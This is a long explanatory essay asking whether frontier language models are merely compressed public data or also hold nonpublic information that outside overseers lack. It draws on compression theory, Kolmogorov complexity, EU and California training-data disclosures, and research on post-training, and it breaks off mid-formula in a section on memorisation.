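# Nonpublic training ingredients and the view of AI models as compressed public data

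## What the framing claims and what frontier models are trained on

A large language model is a program that predicts text and, after further training, answers questions and carries out tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on a very large amount of text, much of it from the open web. Many people therefore think of a model as public text compressed with a great deal of computation.

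Regulators, auditors and researchers have to judge models that often contain more knowledge than they have themselves. They usually work as outside overseers, without the developer's access to the model's weights, data or training process. If a model contains nothing but processed public text, such an overseer lacks only computing power. But the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, also use private archives, users' conversations, paid human feedback and other nonpublic ingredients. An overseer may then also lack information that more computing power would not supply.

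### How developers train a language model

Developers train a model in two stages, starting with pretraining. The developer gathers a corpus, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds it to the model one stretch at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. After a very large number of these steps, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. It is still a poor assistant because it may follow a question with another question, which is as natural a continuation as an answer.

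Post-training shapes this raw predictor. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate demonstrations, which are sample conversations in which people or other models respond well. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or takes a series of actions, a grader scores the result, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person who picks the better of two answers, a second model that predicts which answer a person would pick, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. To train a model on longer tasks, a developer needs a reinforcement learning environment, which combines a set of tasks, a simulated or real setting to act in, and a grader.

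Both stages also use synthetic data and curation. Synthetic data is training data that AI models write. Curation means choosing, filtering, weighting and ordering the data. It determines which small part of everything ever written the model is trained on, and how often.

All this takes far more computation than any single answer does afterwards. Computer scientists call computation amortized when it is done once and the result is stored, so that later answers need little further work. A printed table of logarithms is an old example. Its compilers calculated for years, and a navigator could then look up a value in seconds. A model's weights play a similar role, although they also yield answers to questions that nobody worked out in advance. An overseer who starts from the raw text would have to redo the computation.

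### Prediction as compression

The link between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) recounts. Suppose a sender and a receiver hold copies of the same predictive model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. Likely text should get a short code and unlikely text a long one. The ideal length for something with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token at 1 in 1,024 costs ten. A whole text x₁ … xₙ then costs

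−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

bits, where each term depends on the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, comes within a bit or two of this ideal. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the four letters "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The model then gives I a probability of 0.6, so the coder narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. After two more letters, it writes down a short binary number inside the final interval, here seven bits long. Better predictions leave a wider final interval, which takes fewer bits to specify. A receiver with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the text exactly.

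The expected length of this code is the model's cross-entropy on the text, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) restates. Pretraining reduces this cross-entropy, so it is a search for a good compressor of the corpus, even if no one ever uses the model to compress a file.

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared language models with standard compression programs on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, compressed the Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mostly on text, compressed the image patches to 43.4%, compared with 58.5% for the specialised image format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the specialised audio format FLAC.

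These figures leave out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. The smaller Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and when Delétang and colleagues included it, the "compressed" gigabyte of Wikipedia came to more than 14 times its original size. So a model compresses its data in the strict sense only if the data are much larger than the model, as they are for frontier models. *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay by the Princeton researcher Conklin, compares tens of terabytes of raw text with a model on the order of gigabytes.

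Popular versions of the picture drop the separate code and treat the weights alone as the compressed file. The best-known version is Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, published in the New Yorker in February 2023. It opens with a photocopier that labelled three rooms on a floor plan with the same area because its compression had treated similar-looking patches as identical. Chiang argues that ChatGPT keeps much of the information on the web but returns only an approximation, and that its fluent grammar makes the approximation hard to notice. In an introductory lecture that November, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, likened a file of weights to a zip file of the internet, but noted that a zip file restores its contents exactly and a model does not.

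*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theory of computation blog Computational Complexity, disputed the JPEG comparison and likened a model to concentrated orange juice instead. On this view, human writing is one random sample of what people could have written. Training removes the randomness as a factory removes water from juice, and adding randomness back produces some version of the original. In both comparisons, everything the model holds came from the text, which is the point that matters for overseers.

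Every lossy compressor needs a goal that determines which details to discard, and in pretraining that goal is to predict the next token. When a developer then trains the model on people's preferences, the goal becomes to produce responses that people like, and Conklin argues in an essay that the same weights reorganise around this new task. The preferences come from people whom the developer asked or observed, so even on a compression account, a finished model has a second input besides the web.

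### The framing and two kinds of gap

These images describe what the weights contain, but the framing also makes a claim about what an outsider could work out. If D is the data, A is the training procedure and r is the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the weights, then the model is M = A(D, r). Anyone who has A, D and r can run the procedure to obtain M and every answer M would give. The full claim is that if a model is the output of a known procedure run on public data, an outsider with enough computing power could recompute it, so any advantage the model has over that outsider is computational.

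Compression theory has a closely related argument. Delétang and colleagues describe two ways to account for the size of a compressor's model. The sender can transmit the weights and the coded data, or transmit only the training script and the coded data and have the receiver retrain the model step by step while decoding. Like the second method, the framing relies on computation in place of transmission. The researchers used the first method because the second would have required training the model during both encoding and decoding, which would have taken a great deal of computation.

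That scheme works equally well for a private archive, provided the receiver gets the archive. The conclusion about overseers therefore depends on the words "known" and "public". If D includes one confidential document, or A includes one unpublished filter, an outsider can no longer run the same computation. The model's residual information, which is what someone with the public data would still have to supply, is at most about as long as the missing inputs.

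"Public" here means material that an outside overseer could obtain at ordinary cost. That clearly includes a Wikipedia article and excludes a stranger's chat history. Paywalled journals, printed books that a developer bought, and web pages that their owners have since deleted are borderline cases, which people can classify differently even if they agree on everything else.

A computational gap is an advantage a model has over its overseer that would disappear if the overseer had unlimited computing power, even without access to more data. Suppose someone multiplies two prime numbers and publishes the result, 8,051. A reader can find the factors, 83 and 97, by trying one prime after another. If the number were several hundred digits long, this method would take longer than a lifetime. The published number would still determine the factors, so the reader would lack only the computation needed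 to find them.

An informational gap is an advantage that would remain even if the overseer had unlimited computing power, because the overseer lacks some input. For example, a reader with an unlimited computer could print every possible one-page letter but couldn't tell which one matched a sealed letter. Public facts about the writer can narrow the search, so informational gaps vary in size, and the formula for code length measures them. If the best possible prediction from public facts gives the actual letter a chance of 1 in 1,024, the reader lacks ten bits.

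A real model can have both kinds of advantage in a single answer. Their extent depends on the overseer, because developers let some auditors see more than others. Applying the distinction requires first knowing what went into D.

### What developers disclose

Much of the current evidence comes from European law. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever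 is higher.

Providers were slow to comply. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 and Google launched Gemini 3, the policy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the models' documentation still contained only brief descriptions. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) could find only five summaries by 12 January 2026. A running list kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80.

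OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, describes a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI collected some of the data as late as 6 August. The summary names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and describes the rest of the public material by type.

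Much of the form concerns nonpublic data. Asked whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" and explained that it enters into broad partnerships, which may bring access to nonpublic content such as archives and metadata. It added that it does not pursue partnerships solely to get public data. It also reports private text, image, video and audio datasets from other third parties, and describes their content only as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, subject to their privacy settings. Its synthetic data came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from unnamed specialised internal and third-party models, which supplied examples for reasoning, coding, safety and other targets where specialised data are scarce. OpenAI and its vendors also create data. For instance, the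 company worked with experienced professionals on material that represents real office and knowledge work.

Anthropic had filed a similar account six weeks earlier for its model Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the corpus again exceeds 10 trillion tokens of text and a billion images, with no audio or video. Anthropic reports using both commercially licensed datasets and other private ones. It may use chats and coding sessions when users send feedback or otherwise permit it. It may also add data from employees' use of internal-only model versions, which outsiders could not approximate by opening an account. Some synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. The text corpus includes prompts and preference data that the company used in reinforcement learning, as well as material from physical texts it acquired. The physical texts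 are again a middle case, because an outsider could buy many of the same books but would first need the list.

OpenAI names three released models behind its synthetic data, which someone trying to retrace the training can query. Anthropic gives only the types of model it used, such as speech-to-text and language models. Anthropic mentions preference data, which OpenAI does not list under that name. Anthropic's summary has no entry for paid annotators, but the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, compiled by Stanford CRFM, lists human annotation among the company's ways of acquiring data, so a missing entry in one of these forms is only weak evidence that a company didn't use that kind of data.

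Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a single form covering the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, also lists nonpublic data. The post-training data include instruction examples, reinforcement learning data and human preferences. Google also uses chats from its Gemini apps, private datasets in education, scientific reasoning and mathematics, and data that it acquires or generates in the course of business or gets "directly from its workforce". All three companies thus report nonpublic data in every broad category: bought or licensed, collected from users, generated by machines and made to order.

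The newest models are harder to assess. The AI Accountability Lab's list has no entry for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and the lab has not yet graded the summary for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI states that its GPT-6 Astra disclosures on types and quantities of data apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". That may include GPT-6.2, but OpenAI does not define the phrase.

### What the summaries leave out

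The summaries' largest omission is the proportion of data from each source. The European Commission decided not to require the exact mix, and asks only for the total size of each type of data in one of three very broad ranges. For text, the top range begins at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit. A developer whose corpus was 1% private could therefore submit the same summary as one whose corpus was half private. The summaries show that nonpublic ingredients exist, but not whether they are a trace or a large share. Even exact token counts would not show how much each source matters, because a small set of preference data used late in training can change a model's behaviour more than a far larger set of web pages.

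The Commission deliberately left curation out of the summaries to protect trade secrets, which it says include "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Providers must describe how they remove illegal content, but they do not have to describe how they select data to make a model more capable. If they use AI models to clean or enrich a dataset, for example by writing descriptions of images, they do not have to report this as synthetic data. OpenAI's summary does not mention reinforcement learning environments.

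The Commission's rules also require less detail for more private data. Providers must name large public datasets, but they must name a private dataset only if its use is already publicly known. For licensed data they need to do little more than tick a box, on the reasoning that rightsholders already know about their own contracts. This makes sense for copyright, the law's main focus. For an outside overseer it is backwards, because the forms give the most detail about material that anyone could already get.

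Even the public part is hard to retrace. Under the template, large providers should list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by volume of content. OpenAI and Anthropic give categories instead, such as patent repositories, legal resources and document-sharing sites. The AI Accountability Lab reviewed the 39 summaries it had found by August and reported in *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version, although its dated editions have different contents. An outsider can therefore download petabytes of public text without knowing which of it is in D.

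The lab grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct information) and usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it). GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's got C and D+, and the summary for Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers publish its training data and code, got A and A+. The lab's detailed page *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the summary's section on private data had the lowest transparency score, about 35%. These grades measure how well the summaries meet a legal standard, so a provider could earn a high grade and still train on a great deal of private data.

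An older and stricter measure of disclosure gives a similar result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the indicators were revised in between. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The indicators cover information that the European form omits, including the top five sources by volume for each way of acquiring data, and whether an outsider could replicate the dataset from the description. Wan and colleagues also observe that reinforcement learning and other ways of generating data are shifting attention away from pretraining on the internet, the part of training that the compression picture describes best.

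The table below sets out the ingredients, including environments and training code, which the summaries barely touch.

| Ingredient | What it consists of | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text and datasets | Crawled pages, open-source code, collections such as Common Crawl | Anyone with enough storage, except where owners have deleted pages or put them behind a paywall |
| Purchased physical texts | Books and other printed matter | Anyone with the money and a list of titles, while copies remain on sale; a disputed case of "public" |
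| Licensed and private datasets | Archives, metadata, specialist databases | Only those with whom the owner agrees to deal |
| User data | Chats, coding sessions, ratings, employees' sessions with internal models | The developer; each user has only their own share |
| Demonstrations and preference data | Work samples from professionals, choices between answers | The developer and its vendors; an outsider could commission similar material but not the same |
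| Synthetic data | Text, images and other output from AI models | The developer; an outsider could query released models but not internal ones |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Tasks, settings to act in, graders | The developer and any vendor that built them; for public environments, anyone |
| Curation | Filters, mixing proportions, order of the data | The developer, unless it publishes them |
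| Training code and settings | The procedure itself, including its random choices | The developer, unless it publishes them |

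## The case that the gap is still computational

The strict version of the framing fails if the training data includes even one confidential document, because an outsider can no longer rerun the training. A defender can accept this and still argue that most of the model's advantage comes from computation. The nonpublic ingredients may add very little information to the model, or an overseer might be able to replace them with something just as good.

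Few authors argue for the whole position. Its parts come from alignment research, information theory and the study of culture, mostly from people working on other questions.

### An overseer who has learned from all the data

In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a scheme called "learning the prior", and Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The scheme is meant for an overseer judging a model that has learned from far more data than a person could read. The overseer might approve a plan that looks good only because they don't know what the model knows.

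Barnes illustrates it with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs every husky stands on snow, so a network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. A person would find that rule implausible from the start. The scheme uses this human judgment by searching for a written set of instructions, z, that gives the highest value of

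log Prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing any data. The second measures how well a person who trusted them would predict the label yᵢ of each photograph xᵢ. Models imitate these human judgments during the search, so nobody has to look at every photograph. The highest-scoring instructions might describe a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. People then use the instructions to label new photographs, and another model learns to imitate those people. Ideally, the answers match those of a person who had updated their beliefs on the whole dataset.

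Barnes calls this a research proposal rather than an algorithm, partly because nobody knows how to write down everything a network has learned in a form that people can use. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also treats the idea as an instructive exercise and not a complete plan. As a thought experiment, though, it gives the framing a precise ideal of an overseer with human judgment, all the model's data and unlimited time to think. A real overseer with the same data falls short of this ideal only in processing. But the scheme assumes that whoever runs it has the dataset. An outside overseer has only the public part, so the thought experiment helps the defender only if that part supplies nearly everything that matters.

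In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis. Epic poems, scientific papers and story plots all follow formulas, and a model that has learned the formulas can produce text that appears in no single document. Shalizi takes from the historian Jacques Barzun a distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals, and intellect, the stored product that a community shares. A model provides access to intellect. An earlier essay, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), describes the material that models sample from as "public, digitized representations".

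In the talk, Shalizi lists what models handle badly, including unwritten languages and offline, secretive or genuinely novel material. In the essay, Shalizi counts the workers who supply human feedback among the people whose work reaches the user, and notes that this feedback is meant to move a model away from the distribution of its corpus. Shalizi does not discuss overseers or claim that the online record is complete. The account therefore supports the view that most of a model's knowledge comes from shared writing, but it doesn't show how much comes from elsewhere.

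### The bound on residual information

To quantify the missing part, the defender needs a measure of the information in a single object, such as a file of weights. One such measure is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a file x, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A file of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

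Conditional complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input "for free", in the words of *Algorithmic information theory* (2008). The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. No general method can compute them exactly, but K(x) is at most the length of any program that prints x. The definition sets no limit on running time, so it suits an overseer with unlimited computing power.

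Let P be the public data. The residual information of a model M is then K(M | P), and a bound on it follows in a few steps. Let A be the training code, including any rules for filtering and ordering the data. Let s be the random seed, a number from which a computer generates all the "random" choices in a run, and let N be the nonpublic inputs. Someone could write a program that contains A, s and a compressed copy of N. Given P, this program could unpack N, run the training and print M. Therefore

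K(M | P) ≤ K(A | P) + K(s) + K(N | P) + c,

where c is a small overhead for joining the parts. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) sets out the general rules behind this step. A description of two objects can consist of a description of one, followed by a description of the other given the first. Extra input never raises complexity by more than a constant, so public data can only make the private material cheaper to describe. A private article that closely paraphrases a public one, for instance, adds little to the total.

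If N is empty and the overseer already has A and s, almost no information about the model is missing. This is the compression framing, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) state as K(M | D) = 0 in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, assuming that the starting model and the training procedure are known.

The bound does not include the weights because the receiver can reproduce them by retraining the model while decoding. This is called prequential coding, and it is the same idea behind the scheme that Delétang and colleagues decided not to use. In the version that *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes, the sender transmits only the labels of a dataset, and the receiver still ends up with the trained model. Training usually involves random choices, which Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*,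 handle by having both sides agree on a seed in advance.

The receiver needs a lot of computation to decode the short message. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) puts the decoding time at about six operations per parameter per training token. For a model with a trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that comes to 6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as the original training took. The defender uses "computational gap" to mean that a description is short but takes a very large amount of computation to run.

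Real training runs complicate the bound in two ways. Parallel chips can add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences change the final weights even when the random seed is fixed. Reproducing the exact weights might require a very long log of these differences. The defender can reply that rounding errors contain no knowledge about the world, and aim instead for a model that the same procedure could equally well have produced. Curation can also take more than a few lines of code. If a developer chose pages by hand, the list of choices would take up to one bit per candidate page, or 125 megabytes for a billion pages.

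### What reinforcement learning adds to the total

The millions of trial answers a model may write during reinforcement learning add nothing to the bound, even though outsiders can't see them. An overseer who has reconstructed the weights up to that point and has the sampling seed can regenerate every trial answer word for word. The same is true of synthetic data if the overseer can also reconstruct the model that wrote it.

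A program that checks answers adds its length to the inputs only once, however many grades it gives, but a grade from outside the computation, such as a person's verdict or a laboratory test result, adds new information each time. A pass-or-fail grade adds at most one bit, and less if the outcome is predictable. If 99% of answers pass, each grade adds about 0.08 bits on average. A score from one to ten can add up to 3.3 bits, and a written critique far more. If the model acts in a setting that responds to it, such as a live website or a conversation with a customer, those responses also count as inputs.

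Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes this kind of count for real training runs. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so at one bit per attempt it received about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts and so received about 660 kilobytes. The researchers also tested whether so little information would fit in a small number of parameters. They froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained only an add-on of about 3 million parameters. With reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it learned as well as a model whose weights could all change.

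### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits per parameter, using one million choices between pairs of answers and 100 million outside pass-or-fail grades. Suppose the model also wrote the answers itself. The table shows the most that each input can add to the residual information, with the size of the weights for comparison. It also includes a trillion tokens of licensed text, which the developer might add in pretraining.

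| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | 1 million × 1 bit | 125 kilobytes |
| Outside pass-or-fail grades | 100 million × 1 bit | 12.5 megabytes |
| Licensed text | 1 trillion tokens × 2 bits | 250 gigabytes |
| Model weights | 1 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 2 terabytes |

The preferences and grades together are less than 1/150,000 the size of the weights. The argument from size is that if all the information people provided in post-training takes up no more space than a few digital photographs, the rest of the model must have come from somewhere else.

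The table leaves out the questions the model was answering. If a million private questions average 100 tokens, they take up 25 megabytes at 2 bits per token, 200 times as much as the choices. The total is still below 40 megabytes. The size of the weights is also a rough yardstick, because a file can be much larger than the information in it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* warns that subtracting one code length from another, a common way to isolate a model's share, does not give a strict upper bound.

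The licensed text changes the result because it could add 250 gigabytes, one eighth of the size of the weights. That assumes two bits per token, which is a fairly low estimate. Llama 2's compression of Wikipedia to 8.9% works out at nearly three bits per token, if a token averages four characters. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also uses about three bits as the information in each training token. At three bits per token, the licensed text comes to 375 gigabytes. A trillion tokens would fill 10 million books of 100,000 tokens each.

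The gap could be small even with an upper bound of 250 gigabytes, because much of the text may repeat what is already public and the model may have retained little of the rest. But 250 gigabytes is too large for the argument from size, which works only when the bound is small. That argument therefore applies well to choices and grades but hardly at all to private archives. In their published summaries, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report licensed or private datasets but not their sizes, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies to a frontier model.

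The amount of information is also a poor guide to its importance. A single bit can record whether an unpublished drug trial succeeded. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar point about training. Pretraining supplies far more bits than rewards do, but most of them concern details of wording that are irrelevant to a given task. The few bits from a reward are all about success at the task, so they can change behaviour a great deal. The essay adds that this works only if the base model is already a small number of bits away from the desired behaviour. The defender can therefore answer that these bits steer abilities that pretraining had already built.

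### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed a version of this answer in 2023. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which style and format to use. As evidence, they showed that training a pretrained model on 1,000 examples could make it follow instructions well. If they were right, the nonpublic feedback would change how a model presents its knowledge but leave the knowledge mostly unchanged.

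Later experiments showed that this was too simple. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained models on increasing numbers of examples. A handful was enough to change the style, but performance in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept improving as they added more. With suitable post-training, models also became better at using knowledge that was not in their pretraining data. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, counted knowledge as superficial if retraining only a model's output layer could supply it. Such knowledge was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but not for school mathematics or a test of truthfulness.

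The dispute arose partly because words such as "knowledge" were vague. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a measure close to Kolmogorov complexity. It is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, where the program can use the pretrained model without counting the model's size. The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The length of any program that reaches the score is an upper bound on the information that adaptation needs.

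Some of the programs were very short. The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the open model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. These results fit the view that pretraining had supplied most of what the tasks required.

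The last gains required longer programs. With about 150 kilobytes, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs did not improve its score substantially. The 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of its weights. That figure probably overstates the information involved. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate the mathematics training data at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or under 4 megabytes, so a program that replayed the training from those data should be far shorter.

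A defender can still hold a weaker form of the hypothesis, that on some tasks a small amount of information is enough to bring out most of a pretrained model's ability. This does not account for any gap that comes from pretraining data, because the measurements take the pretrained model as given and used open models whose training data anyone can inspect. A frontier model may have learned from private archives during pretraining, and those archives would still be private even if post-training added little.

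### Whether a substitute would do

The defender's second argument is that an overseer doesn't need the developer's exact inputs. If the developer paid doctors to compare medical answers, the overseer could pay other doctors, and it could write its own 10,000 programming tasks to replace the developer's 10,000. The results above offer some support, because good performance on the tasks studied did not depend on one irreplaceable set of data. Zhou and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples, which a small team could write, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues often found that quite different programs could greatly improve the same model's scores.

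But an equivalent substitute can recover very little of the original data. Suppose the overseer's doctors agree with the developer's doctors on 75% of the pairs, and the disagreements are random. Knowing the substitute choices reduces the uncertainty about each original choice from one bit to 0.81 bits, so a million original choices would still take about 101 kilobytes to specify, down from 125. Yet models trained on the two sets might give very similar medical advice, because training picks up mainly what the doctors have in common and much of the random disagreement averages out.

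Substitution therefore works for patterns that many people could supply, such as what doctors generally consider a clear answer or how accountants usually lay out a spreadsheet. It fails for facts that only one source has. A second newspaper's archive would teach a model the style of news reports and cover most of the same elections, but would not contain the first paper's unpublished interviews. User data contains both patterns and unique facts. An overseer could recruit volunteers to chat with a model and learn what people commonly ask, but not what particular users told the developer's model.

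Even where substitution works, it doesn't make the gap computational, because doctors who compare answers supply judgments that may appear nowhere in the public record. One could stretch "public" to include any judgment an overseer can buy at ordinary cost, just as one might count a printed book as public. The framing would then still hold for much of the human feedback, but the overseer would need money for experts as well as computers, and would have to know which experts to hire.

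## The case that models hold information outsiders lack

The argument from size counts all missing information equally. An opponent of the framing can accept that feedback and grades add only megabytes but still reject the conclusion, because even a very short piece of information may be impossible to derive from public data. If the right answer to a question depends on that information, an overseer who lacks it can reason perfectly and still misjudge the model's answer.

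### Short facts that computation cannot supply

A 256-bit encryption key is in effect a record of 256 coin tosses. It takes up 32 bytes, about as much as a short postal address. A computer with unlimited power could list all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, but it couldn't identify the real one if nobody had published anything that depends on it.

The condition about publication matters because an unlimited computer could recover the key from a long encrypted message that the key's owner had posted. It could try every key until one turned the message into readable text, since a wrong key almost always produces gibberish. Outsiders would then lack only the computing power to find the key, as with the factors of a published number.

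Unpublished drug trials are a more practical example. Suppose public evidence about similar drugs gives a new drug a 90% chance of working. A company tests it, finds that it doesn't work, and doesn't publish the result. Learning of the failure would give an outsider log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. A model trained on the company's files could advise against the drug. An overseer who had read every public study would conclude that this advice was probably wrong. More thought wouldn't help, because 90% was the right estimate from the public evidence.

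Even an unlimited computer could not simulate the trial from the public laws of chemistry alone, because it would need the state of each patient's body as a starting point, and nobody has published that either.

### Knowledge that nobody had written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to think that public text is missing more than a few secrets. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say which features they used. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Public text contains little of it directly, because the people who have it can't fully put it into words.

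Much other knowledge is missing from the public record because nobody has asked the people who have it. An experienced insurance adjuster, for example, could explain which repair bills look padded. If a developer pays the adjuster to comment on a hundred bills, this knowledge becomes text that outsiders don't have. Training data may also capture some knowledge that experts can't put into words, since they can often pick the better of two answers without being able to explain why.

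Users add material of another kind. They paste in contracts, error logs and draft papers, which somebody has written down but not published.

Polanyi's point shows that public text is incomplete, but when many people share a skill, an overseer can still pay for a substitute for what is missing. The case is stronger for things only one firm's staff know, such as why a particular factory line keeps failing.

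### Developers' own view of their data

Developers have argued in court that the value of their data depends on secrecy. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including its sources, its size and how they cleaned it. Three days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block it.

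xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that information about its datasets is valuable "precisely because it is unknown". A model trained on sources that rivals lack can respond in ways that their models cannot. xAI gives each employee access only to the datasets they need, and only for as long as a project requires them. It would have little reason to do this if its models contained only what every competitor could already collect.

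Details in the motion also support the view that models are compressed public data. One of its main examples is legal text. xAI argues that every developer might think of the courts' own websites, but that a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office, could give a company an edge. Outsiders can read both of those sources. xAI also predicts that if it named its sources, competitors would "immediately move to acquire" any they were missing. For data of this kind, the secret is a list of sources, perhaps a few kilobytes long, and an outsider with the list could get the contents. The motion's only example of nonpublic content is a set of briefs on common legal questions that a hypothetical developer assembles to train a legal model.

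On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law (AB2013) while xAI's challenge continued, because he found the company's trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI had conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, so the ruling leaves open whether xAI has any. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their disclosures without suing, though in terms too general to reveal much.

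xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the ruling. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. California's lawyers maintain that xAI has yet to identify one specific trade secret that the law would make it publish. In a brief supporting the state, a group of AI researchers argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A broad ruling for the company on free-speech grounds could also weaken other states' AI disclosure laws, lawyers told Transformer for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

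The suit is good evidence of what one developer believes, or at least finds useful to argue, but researchers have to test models to learn whether nonpublic text stays in them.

### How much a model can memorise

A model that completes a sentence correctly may have stored that sentence or may simply be good at predicting sentences. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity. If R is a reference model that captures the general patterns in a kind of text, the amount that a trained model M has memorised about a passage x is

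K(x | R) − K(x | R, M).

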